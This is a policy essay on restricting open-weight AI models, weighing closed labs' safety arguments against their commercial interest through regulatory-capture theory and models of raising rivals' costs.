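# Safety Argument and Incumbent Interest in the Regulation of Open-Weight AI

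## Open-weight models and the ways to restrict them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through an app or a programming interface (API). The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months, and governments have begun to ask whether they should restrict the most capable open-weight models. Much of the argument for restriction comes from companies that sell closed models, especially OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies are incumbents, established firms that a new rule could protect from rivals. Axios noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that closed labs "stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models". Their warnings may still be correct, so policymakers have to judge rules whose advocates know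 the technology well but would also profit from the restrictions.

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights, often called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Training sets the weights through small, repeated adjustments. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. Anyone who copies the file of weights has the trained model without paying to train it.

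A person with that file can run the model without telling anyone. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), they can also fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples), combine it with other models, compress it for cheaper machines, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into an agent that uses tools, and pass on the result. The largest models still require expensive hardware and skill. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that misuse at the frontier comes mostly from well-resourced actors. But one such group can remove the safeguards and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to download.

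### Open-weight and open-source

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access that developers can choose from: a model that nobody outside the company can use, a model that people can use through a chat application, a model that other software can call, a hosted model that customers can fine-tune, a model with downloadable weights, a release that adds training data and code but restricts use, and a release of all of these with no restrictions. The first four are usually called "closed". The last three all have open weights, but only the final one is open source in the programmers' sense, though companies and journalists often use the term for all three.

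The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has tried to define the term for AI. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to supply the parameters, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, and a detailed account of the data, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. Volunteers who tested existing models against the definition found that OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and Pythia, from the group EleutherAI, met it, while Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not.

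In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2024) argued that even the Open Source Initiative's definition is too lax, because a developer can meet it while keeping some training data secret. He regards that data as the source code of a neural network. The Initiative answers that privacy and copyright law often forbid resharing data, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Schneier also suspected that companies wanting both secrecy and the open-source label had co-opted the Initiative, which extends the suspicion of self-interest to firms on the open side of the dispute.

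The open-source label also has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties unless the developer earns money from them, as Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. Singapore's framework expects an open-source release to include everything needed to retrain the model from scratch, so a model can count as open source under the EU's act but not under Singapore's framework.

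The weights matter most in a dispute about restriction because they let someone repurpose a model. Licence terms do little to prevent this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use but whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

### What the developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, limit or cut off a customer, repair a safeguard and retire the model. It can do none of these things with a copy that someone else downloads. The developer's inability to monitor use or withdraw a release drives the whole dispute over open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bases the case for caution on these two limits. Axios observed that supporters of open weights see the same limits as strengths, because no single company can decide who uses a model or how.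 A hospital that runs a model on its own machines, for instance, need not send patient records to anyone.

Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Some of these authors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights, so the point does not come only from competitors of open-weight developers. Irreversibility is a reason to test a model before publication rather than afterwards, but it is not evidence of how dangerous any particular model is.

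Both properties are matters of degree. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though determined ones can find copies elsewhere. Copies are also hard to recognise. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes models that end up in other products under new names, with no sign of their origin. Companies can also lose control of closed models. Customers can sometimes use a company's own fine-tuning service to override its safeguards, and a thief who took the weights would have everything that a downloader has, although, according to the safety report, no confirmed theft was known as of December 2025.

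A middle course is to release a model in stages. Z.AI gave vetted security partners controlled access to its model GLM-5.3, then widened access through its API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Staging delays the publication of the weights, which is irreversible, and gives the developer a chance to cancel it.

### Kinds of restriction

Governments, and in one case companies themselves, have seven main ways to restrict open-weight models.

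- A ban by country of origin forbids people or firms to use models from a named country, whatever those models can do.
- A licence to publish makes it unlawful to release weights without a government's permission.
- Testing above a capability threshold obliges a developer to test a model before release once it can do certain dangerous things, whether its weights are open or closed.
- Liability for what others do with the model lets victims or the state sue the developer over harm that a user causes.
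- Measures against distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, block or punish the copying of a closed model's abilities.
- A procurement ban keeps public bodies, and sometimes their contractors, from buying or using certain models.
- An official warning tells buyers that an agency considers a model risky and leaves the choice to them.

American lawmakers and officials have already proposed several of these restrictions. Just Security reports that Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of all Chinese models, including open ones, and that California's Senate Bill 1047, a safety bill, drew an intense backlash for covering open models before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Biden administration's export controls on weights applied only to closed models.

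By October 2026 Washington had settled on measures short of a general ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of technical defences, procurement bans and support for American open models. Private companies run some of the defences. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning. Officials have also discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The disclosure would act much like a warning, by embarrassing the companies.

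The Commerce Department's Entity List is an export control that limits what others may supply to a listed firm. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the department considered adding several Chinese labs to the list, and describes this as effectively blocking American access to their technology. But Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, is already listed, and the House Homeland Security Committee complains that anyone can still download its newest weights.

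A ban aimed at downloads would have to act on intermediaries. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that this could work because most people would get a dangerous model from Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) also sees a role for controls after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Neither approach would restore the developer's control over copies already in private hands.

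A neutrally worded law can still affect companies unequally. A law requiring every developer to be able to switch off every copy of its model would apply to all companies, but it would effectively forbid open weights. A capability threshold can have a subtler effect. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones, because they have no monitoring or account controls. There is a safety reason for that difference, but it would also put a heavier burden on the closed labs' competitors.

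### Who earns from what

Closed labs charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes. Moonshot does too, but it charges less. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, put its price at half that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Buyers still pay extra for the most capable model, but according to the newsletter Interconnects, the cost of a task drops sharply once a permissively licensed open model can do it. The premium a closed lab can charge therefore depends on its models staying ahead of open ones.

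Closed models have led open-weight models by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' benchmark scores. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If a ban on Chinese models left American buyers with Ergo as the best free alternative, closed labs would go nearly twice as long without an open rival of equal ability. This estimate is crude because benchmark scores are a loose guide to what customers will pay, but it shows that closed labs have a commercial interest in such a ban.

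Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share-sale filing as showing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power. Anthropic will need paying customers for a long time to meet those commitments.

Qiu and colleagues offer a simple account of why a developer opens or closes a model. Let ω stand for openness, from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public). The developer's income is

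(εω + δ(1 − ω)) · r,

where r is the revenue that the finished product earns, δ is the share of it that the developer can bargain for, and ε is the value of a good reputation, expressed as a fraction of the same revenue. Opening the model trades direct payment for reputation. It also moves the cost of running the model to its users, and it spares the developer a regulatory penalty if ω reaches the level that the law counts as open source. In this model, developers generally prefer to close their products as performance rises, because a strong model sells without outside improvement. That fits Google, which releases weaker open models beside its strong closed ones. OpenAI, too, has published open weights while selling its best models closed. Such firms could lose from a rule against all open weights and gain from one that catches only the strongest.

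Moonshot fits less well, since it gives away a model close to the frontier. Limited computing capacity may be part of the reason. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Because the weights are public, other companies can run the model for customers Moonshot could not serve. The House Homeland Security Committee says that Chinese developers bear heavy losses, with state support, to make foreign users dependent. It adds that some have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Both accounts could be true. Either way, Chinese labs lose customers and influence if other countries shut out their models.

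Chipmakers such as Nvidia sell the processors that large models run on, whether open or closed. A free model that thousands of firms run themselves creates more buyers for those processors, so chipmakers have a commercial reason to oppose most restrictions. Cloud companies rent out these processors and share that reason, but their position is mixed. Google sells closed models, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic and also released Ergo.

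Start-ups and larger firms build products on weights they did not pay to train. The House investigation examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and found that low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance drew American companies to Chinese models. A restriction would raise these users' bills or make their products worse. Relying on open weights is also risky, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026), because a firm with only the weights cannot rebuild the model from different data, and the next version may come under a stricter licence or stay closed. Academic researchers have a stake too, because some of their work requires direct access to a model's parameters.

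### Motive, effect and justification

Accusations are easy to make when every side has so much money at stake. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has said that scrutiny of open weights could amount to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Amodei has denied wanting to ban open weights. According to the essay *Responsibility follows control*, whose author favors open weights, Amodei called models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

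Even if Sacks is right about who would gain from such tests and Amodei is sincere in asking for them, the tests could be a good or a bad idea. The motive for a rule is the reason a backer wants it. Its effect is what it does once in force, including who gains and who loses. Its justification depends on whether the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs its drawbacks, compared with the other rules on offer.

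People's motives for supporting or opposing a restriction on open-weight models don't determine whether it is useful. Suppose the head of a closed lab honestly fears that a downloadable model will help someone build a weapon, and asks for a rule requiring a licence to publish such models. The rule would remove some of the lab's cheapest competitors, but it would prevent very little if closed models and older downloads already gave the same help. If the new model did make the difference, the rule would be useful even if the lab head had asked for it cynically. Similarly, Nvidia or a start-up may oppose a rule to protect its sales and still be right that the rule is bad.

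So for any proposed restriction, regulators need to ask whether it would prevent enough harm to justify the burden on users, researchers and competitors, and whether another rule could prevent as much harm while sheltering incumbents less. A company's motives matter to the answer mainly where officials have to take its word. Closed labs know things about their unreleased models that no outsider can check, so a lab's reasons for speaking affect how far anyone should believe it. Those reasons matter much less when independent testers can examine the model.

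## What has to be shown before a rule counts as captured

Anyone who calls a rule captured is claiming that an industry wanted the rule for its own benefit, that the industry got that benefit, and that the public is worse off as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence. People who allege capture often prove only that a firm benefited, partly because the economists who developed the theory treated that as nearly enough proof.

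### Why economists came to expect capture

Economists use "rent" to mean income above what someone would need to keep doing the same work, such as the extra profit of a company with no competitors. Rent-seeking means trying to gain such income through government favour rather than by producing something of value. Gordon Tullock described the problem in a 1967 article on tariffs, monopolies and theft. Besides moving money from consumers to producers, a tariff leads producers to spend time and money obtaining it and their opponents to spend time and money trying to stop it, and society gets nothing for that spending. Anne Krueger gave rent-seeking its name in a 1974 article about import licences. Where governments allotted licences according to factory size, firms had a reason to build larger factories than they needed.

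A firm can seek rents and fail. Lobbying records can therefore prove rent-seeking without proving capture, which requires that policy actually moved.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated regulation as something that politicians supply in return for votes and money. An industry might want a subsidy, fixed prices, barriers against new firms or limits on substitute products. His examples included occupational licences and state weight limits on trucks, which competed with the railways. In Stigler's terms, a closed lab that wanted a ban on open-weight models would be asking for a limit on a substitute. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) relies on Stigler's conclusion to argue against writing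 new laws for each new technology.

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small industry can defeat a large public. Suppose a restriction costs 50 million people $10 a year each and earns five companies $100 million each. The total loss equals the total gain, but no individual will hire a lobbyist over $10, while each company can afford several. Members of the public also have a reason to leave the work to others, because they will share in any victory whether or not they helped. The dispute over open weights only partly fits this pattern. Researchers and ordinary users are scattered, but chipmakers and large companies that build on free models have enough at stake to lobby for themselves.

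Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, modified Stigler's theory in 1976. Consumers vote too, so a politician who gives an industry everything it wants will lose support. In Peltzman's model the politician chooses a regulated price, p, to maximise political support, M. Support falls as the price rises and grows with the industry's profit, π. The best price for the politician satisfies

(∂M/∂π) · (dπ/dp) = −∂M/∂p.

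The left side is the support gained from the industry when a slightly higher price raises its profit. The right side is the support lost among consumers. Because that loss is greater than zero, profit must still be rising with price at the point the politician chooses. A monopolist would keep raising the price until profit stopped rising, so the politician's price is below the monopoly price and gives the industry some protection, but less than it would choose for itself.

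Peltzman's model predicts partial restrictions on open-weight models, since their users would resent a complete ban. The US government has stopped short of a general ban. But officials who cared only about the public could have done the same after weighing the safety benefits against the burden on users, so the compromise is weak evidence for either explanation.

### A stricter standard

Stigler wrote that if a law's announced purpose did not match its effects, analysts should deduce the intended effects from the actual ones. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this a casual standard of causal inference and blame it for decades of over-diagnosing capture. They cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that the method risks circularity. Every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some, along with an organisation that represents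 them.

The two scholars define capture as a process or result in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To establish it, they require three things:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for critics to prove it wrong;
- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
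- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss leave open how to define the public interest. An analyst could base the definition on the repeated decisions of democratic majorities or on a cost-benefit analysis, but must state and defend the choice. "Safety" or "innovation" alone would be too vague. An analyst of an open-weight restriction might say that the public interest lies in preventing the most serious misuse with the least loss of access. Evidence that the restriction would stop very little misuse, or that a rule that restricted access less would stop as much, would then count against the restriction.

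This standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled entry to the American airline industry, is probably the closest match in the United States, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. They accept that their test may miss real cases, but consider the number of false accusations a bigger problem. That trade-off makes sense for scholars judging an old rule. A legislator considering a bill, however, must decide before policy has shifted, and companies may not disclose their intentions, so failing to prove capture would be a poor reason to pass the bill.

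Capture also comes in degrees. A rule is weakly captured if industry influence makes it worse but the public still does better with it than with no rule. It is strongly captured if the public would do better to abolish it or replace it completely. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, express the difference in a short formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the harm that capture adds, and η the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth having. Capture is strong when

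B − K − C < η,

and weak when the regulation still clears that bar despite the harm. Suppose a testing rule for AI models would bring benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, and any net gain is enough to justify it. If lobbyists add an exemption that does 25 units of harm, the public still gains 15. Removing the exemption would be best, but the rule would be worth keeping even with it. If the harm reached 50, the public would lose 10 and would be better off without the rule.

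The formula measures harm to the public rather than the regulator's loyalties. A rule that officials wrote entirely to please an industry can still be only weakly captured if it does more good than harm. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation suffers from weak capture at worst. If they are right, even proven capture will usually call for amendment instead of repeal.

### The missing premises

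The common argument about AI companies runs as follows:

1. The firm asked for the rule.
2. The firm gains from the rule.
3. Therefore the rule is captured.

A firm can ask for a rule and benefit from it without the rule being captured. For example, a maker of smoke alarms might ask for a law requiring them in rented homes, and the law might save many lives at little cost. The firm's request and its benefit don't show how the rule compares with what the public would otherwise have had, or that the request changed anything.

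The argument needs three more premises. The first is that the rule serves the public worse than some alternative that officials could have adopted. The second is that officials would probably have chosen that alternative, or something closer to it, if the firm had stayed out. The third is that the firm meant to bring about the change. Successive drafts of a bill can help show what officials would have done without the firm, especially if a clause appeared after a meeting with the firm and nobody else wanted it. Internal documents can help establish intent. To show that the public lost, an analyst has to study the danger and the other ways to reduce it.

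Incumbents can benefit from a rule without having captured the regulator. In 1927, the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which left less room for new stations. Scholars treated this as a classic case of capture by the existing stations. Moss and Decker reexamined the historical record and, as Moss and Carpenter report, found no evidence that broadcasters had tried to exert improper influence. Broadcasters would have had little need to, because every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the refusal as a way to keep costs down and reception good. The existing stations gained, but the commission would very probably have made the same decision without them.

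Statistics on who bears the cost of a rule are also not enough to show capture. Bartel and Thomas, two economists whose work Carpenter and Moss criticise, found that American workplace safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in southern states. They called the result predation. They anticipated the objection that unequal costs might be an innocent by-product of protecting workers and the environment, but argued that enforcement had made the inequality worse than it had to be. Such evidence helps, since needless inequality is harder to explain as a by-product, but the enforcement would still have to be linked to something the favoured firms did.

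Carpenter and Moss say that for a rule to count as captured, an industry must "actively and knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest. Suppose a closed lab sincerely overestimates the danger of open-weight models and wins a ban that does more harm than good. Read strictly, their definition would exclude this ban because the lab believed it was protecting the public, even though the ban would be just as harmful as one sought knowingly. Other definitions don't require intent, so two people can agree on every fact about a rule and still disagree about whether it is captured. A policymaker can decide whether to repeal the ban without settling that disagreement.

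### Influence without corruption

Capture can occur without a bribe or a dishonest official. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that it often works through unequal expertise, the movement of staff between government and industry, and the power to set the agenda.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" in a 2010 article on how American agencies make rules. Agencies must consider the comments they receive, and courts can overturn a rule if an agency ignores an important one. Commenters don't have to be brief, so a well-funded industry can submit more technical material than officials can properly assess and more than a consumer group can afford to answer. Even if every page is accurate, the industry gains control because nobody else can keep up.

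Withholding information can have a similar effect, since officials then have to rely on a closed lab's account of its unreleased models. But this dependence is weak evidence of capture. In Nolan McCarty's model of complex regulation, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, officials may have to rely on industry knowledge even when they are trying to serve the public. The resulting rules may favour industry and still be better than either banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

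James Kwak's "cultural capture" works through what regulators believe. In Kwak's account of finance before the 2008 crisis, regulators could come to share bankers' worldview because they identified with the bankers, moved in the same social circles or respected their status. Such regulators think they are serving the public when they advance the industry's agenda. An AI official who admires the engineers at a leading lab could absorb their fears about open weights, and one who came from the open-source movement could just as easily absorb its confidence in them.

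Cultural capture is hard to prove because a regulator who agrees with the industry may have been persuaded by good arguments. Carpenter and Moss hold it to the same standard as every other kind of capture. The resulting policy must harm the public, and the firms must have set out to shape the intellectual climate for their own benefit.

### What experts say about AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* reports on 17 interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted in January and February 2024 about industry influence on rules for general-purpose AI. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States with a few in Britain and the EU. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, the interviewer presented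 a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selectively releasing facts | 9 |
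| Status | Trading on technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing policy through the press | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Giving officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting official processes | 1 |

The counts show which channels these experts considered important, though the list they were shown may have prompted some answers. The counts do not measure how often a channel changed a policy. But the low count for donations and the high one for agenda-setting suggest that an investigator who looked only at donations would miss much of the influence that worried these experts.

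Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, and they do not require proof of intent. Even so, most of their interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time, and the researchers warn against declaring it captured while the debate continues. The public interest was also hard to define. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but there was much less agreement on the other goals.

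Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One pointed out that AI developers had not yet found a successful business to protect. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant because training a model could cost a billion dollars, which would be enough to keep rivals out.

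Both reasons have weakened since early 2024. Anthropic has reported positive cash flow, so it now has a business to protect. The cost of training does less to keep rivals out when another developer pays it and publishes the weights. The interviews are better evidence about the channels of influence than about what closed labs stand to gain in 2026.

Some researchers count signs of influence on a larger scale. AIAL's 2026 study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 articles published around four events, including the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summit in Britain. It found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of corporate capture, and it calls on policymakers and the public to treat the problem as an emergency. Such a count can show that companies are trying hard to shape policy in many places. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, each case would also need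 evidence that policy changed and that the change harmed the public.

Metcalf argued in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that safety rules for AI have enormous potential for capture. Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper attributes this to technical complexity, high stakes and the concentration of power in a few large firms. Complexity makes officials dependent on the companies. High stakes can make a costly rule seem reasonable, and a few firms can organise easily, as Olson's theory predicts. Metcalf is concerned mainly with companies that use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly, for instance by shutting out smaller developers.

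Metcalf's argument gives officials a reason to examine any AI safety rule with particular care, but it does not show whether a given rule is captured. The same conditions would also help companies that wanted to weaken a rule, because officials who cannot assess a technical claim that a model is dangerous will struggle equally to assess a claim that a safeguard is impractical.

### Safety as an argument against regulation

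Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for when firms make regulation less strict than the public interest requires. They think it has become much more common than the kind Stigler described. Firms can unite behind lower costs for all of them, whereas a barrier to entry helps some and hurts others. In AI, closed labs and open-weight developers could both save money if regulators dropped a testing requirement, but a ban on open weights would set them against each other.

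Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use safety work to weaken oversight. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technology that helps a company avoid an existing law and efforts to change the law. They place open-source releases, safety evaluations and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) in the second group. Companies can cite all of these as proof that they already behave responsibly and that binding rules are unnecessary.

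Yew and Judge's main example is evaluation, the testing of what a model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy promising stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has reached a certain capability level. The companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support their voluntary promises. But when California was considering Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of the science of evaluation "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had also called the science nascent in 2023 and urged government to help develop it. Yew and Judge see a circular argument in which evaluation is mature enough for self-regulation, too immature for law, and always in need of more research, some of which the companies fund.

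The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because a company can revise its own policy within weeks if a test proves misleading, while a legislature may take years to correct a statute. The immaturity of the science is a sensible reason not to write a particular test into law, but a much weaker reason to have no legal duty to test. Amodei has since supported mandatory tests for sufficiently capable models.

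Open-weight developers and their allies have made similar arguments about safety and innovation. Google asked the EU to exclude open-source software from the AI Act because of its importance to innovation, and the final act included an exemption with some exceptions. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout Senate Bill 1047. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees separately mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who later co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would exempt it from requirements in the AI Act.

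These companies asked for an exemption from the AI Act and gained from it, but that does not show that they captured the act. The same argument fails against closed labs. Europe might have exempted open-source systems anyway, and the exemption might be good policy. Yew and Judge do not claim that safety techniques are ineffective or that companies' stated reasons are necessarily false. Their evidence shows that a safety practice can help a company resist regulation, but not whether the public lost as a result.

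In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) modelled the choices of a company that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use. They found that badly designed minimum requirements can lower overall safety, because the builder does less when it can rely on the safety work that the law requires of the adapter. One of the European experts in the interview study feared that duties would shift in this way, from the developers of general-purpose models to the firms that deploy them. If developers lobbied for that shift and it made the public less safe than having no rule, the result could be strong capture through too little regulation. Carpenter and Moss suggest that the remedy then may be to replace the rule with a stricter one, since repealing it would leave the developers as free as before.

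## How incumbents gain from safety rules, and who supports the rules with them

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. This effect gives closed labs a possible commercial reason to ask for safety requirements that would also bind them. Chip and cloud companies have a commercial reason to resist many of the same requirements, and both groups have allies who care mainly about the public interest.

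### Raising rivals' costs

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman compared the strategy in their title with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost until a competitor gives up. Predatory pricing is expensive because the large firm loses money faster than its smaller victim and may never recover it. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once. Rivals with higher costs produce less, so the firm can charge more or sell more even if every rival stays in business. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard could shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

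Sometimes the firm accepts a substantial cost. The economist Oliver Williamson analysed an American case in which an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs for all coal producers. It hurt the small ones most because they relied more on labour.

An incumbent gains from such a rule when

ΔR > ΔC,

where ΔR is the extra revenue it earns because competition is weaker, and ΔC is its own added cost.

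Salop and Scheffman reached a version of this condition from a model with one dominant firm and many small rivals. Let p be the market price, x the dominant firm's sales and a the strictness of the rule. Customers buy D(p) in total, the rivals supply S(p, a), and the dominant firm sells the rest:

x = D(p) − S(p, a).

A stricter rule reduces what the rivals supply at any given price. If the dominant firm keeps its own sales constant, the price has to rise. The firm profits if the price rises by more than its average cost, AC:

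∂p/∂a > ∂AC/∂a, for constant x.

Multiplying both sides by x gives the simpler condition that extra revenue must exceed extra cost. If a rule adds 40 cents to a lab's cost per sale and lets it charge $1 more, the lab gains 60 cents on every sale.

The price rises further when customers have few alternatives. A ban on new open-weight models would therefore earn closed labs little if customers could do the same work with models they had already downloaded, but more if the newest models could do valuable work that older ones could not.

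The condition covers only the incumbent's profit, and the public may gain or lose. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, showed that even the combined effect on buyers and sellers can be positive or negative. Their equation for total welfare also includes a term for effects outside the market, which they mostly set aside. The harm that a safety rule prevents, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, would belong in that term, which could be the largest in the equation for a rule on dangerous models.

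### From a testing cost to a ban

Suppose a law requires every developer to pay for a $10 million safety test before releasing a new model. The figures below are invented.

| | Large closed lab | Start-up selling access | Non-profit releasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue or budget | $5,000 million | $40 million | $6 million |
| Left over after current costs | $1,000 million | $8 million | $1 million |
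| Cost of the test | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Left over after the test | $990 million | −$2 million | −$9 million |

The $10 million test costs the lab 0.2 percent of its revenue and the start-up 25 percent. The start-up and the non-profit stop releasing new models. Suppose their former users then bring the lab $35 million in revenue, and the lab spends $14 million serving them. After paying for the test, the lab gains $11 million. If most of those users found another free model, and the lab earned only $15 million from the rest and spent $6 million serving them, the law would leave it $1 million worse off.

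A $10 million test would probably deter few frontier developers, who already pay far more to train a model. It would deter someone who had spent $100,000 fine-tuning another developer's weights, if the law treated the result as a new model. Public funding could remove that barrier without making the tests less thorough.

Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, proved that a firm can gain from a higher fixed cost, even one that falls equally on firms of the same size, if it drives a rival out. For example, two identical firms might each earn $16 million before fixed costs of $10 million, leaving each with a profit of $6 million. One of them persuades the government to adopt a rule that raises each firm's fixed costs to $17 million, so both would lose money if both stayed. If the other firm leaves and the survivor's earnings before fixed costs rise to $36 million, the survivor's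 profit is $19 million, up from $6 million.

The other firm has a reason to be the one that leaves, because it can infer that its competitor would not have sought the higher cost without planning to stay. Hviid and Olczak's general condition is that another competitor reduces each firm's earnings less when there are already many, which holds in most standard models of competition between a few firms. They found that losing a competitor harms consumers, but their model, too, leaves out any accidents the rule might prevent.

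Instead of a test, the law might require developers to monitor users and cut off anyone who misuses a model. The closed lab already keeps accounts and logs, so it might spend another $2 million a year. The start-up, which also sells access through an API, would spend $3 million and stay in business with $5 million left over. A donor could have paid for the non-profit's safety test, but no donation would let it monitor copies of its models on other people's computers. It could comply only by not releasing its weights.

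This law is neutrally worded but acts as a ban on open weights, as would a duty to be able to switch off every copy. Even Moonshot, which could probably pay for the test, could not monitor every copy of a model it had published.

Lawmakers might still have good reason to want the monitoring duty, since monitoring can catch misuse. They could also place it on whoever runs a model for other people, including cloud companies that host open-weight models. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an opinion article against restricting open weights, Stout (2026) argues that firms providing access are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. A duty on hosts would leave publication legal but miss anyone who ran a model privately. Whether it would be enough depends on how much of the danger comes from private users.

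### Who gains when models are free

Chip and cloud companies gain from open weights because their products are complements to AI models, meaning people use the two together. When one complement becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. The programmer Joel Spolsky wrote in Joel on Software (2002) that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." To commoditise a product is to encourage so many interchangeable versions of it that competition pushes its price as low as it can go. He used the idea to explain why large public companies were paying teams of programmers to work on open-source software.

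The essay *Laws of Tech* describes an alternative to owning every stage of production, in which a company dominates one layer of an industry and encourages fierce competition in the others. The finished product becomes cheaper, more people buy it, and most of the benefit goes to the company that controls the scarce layer.

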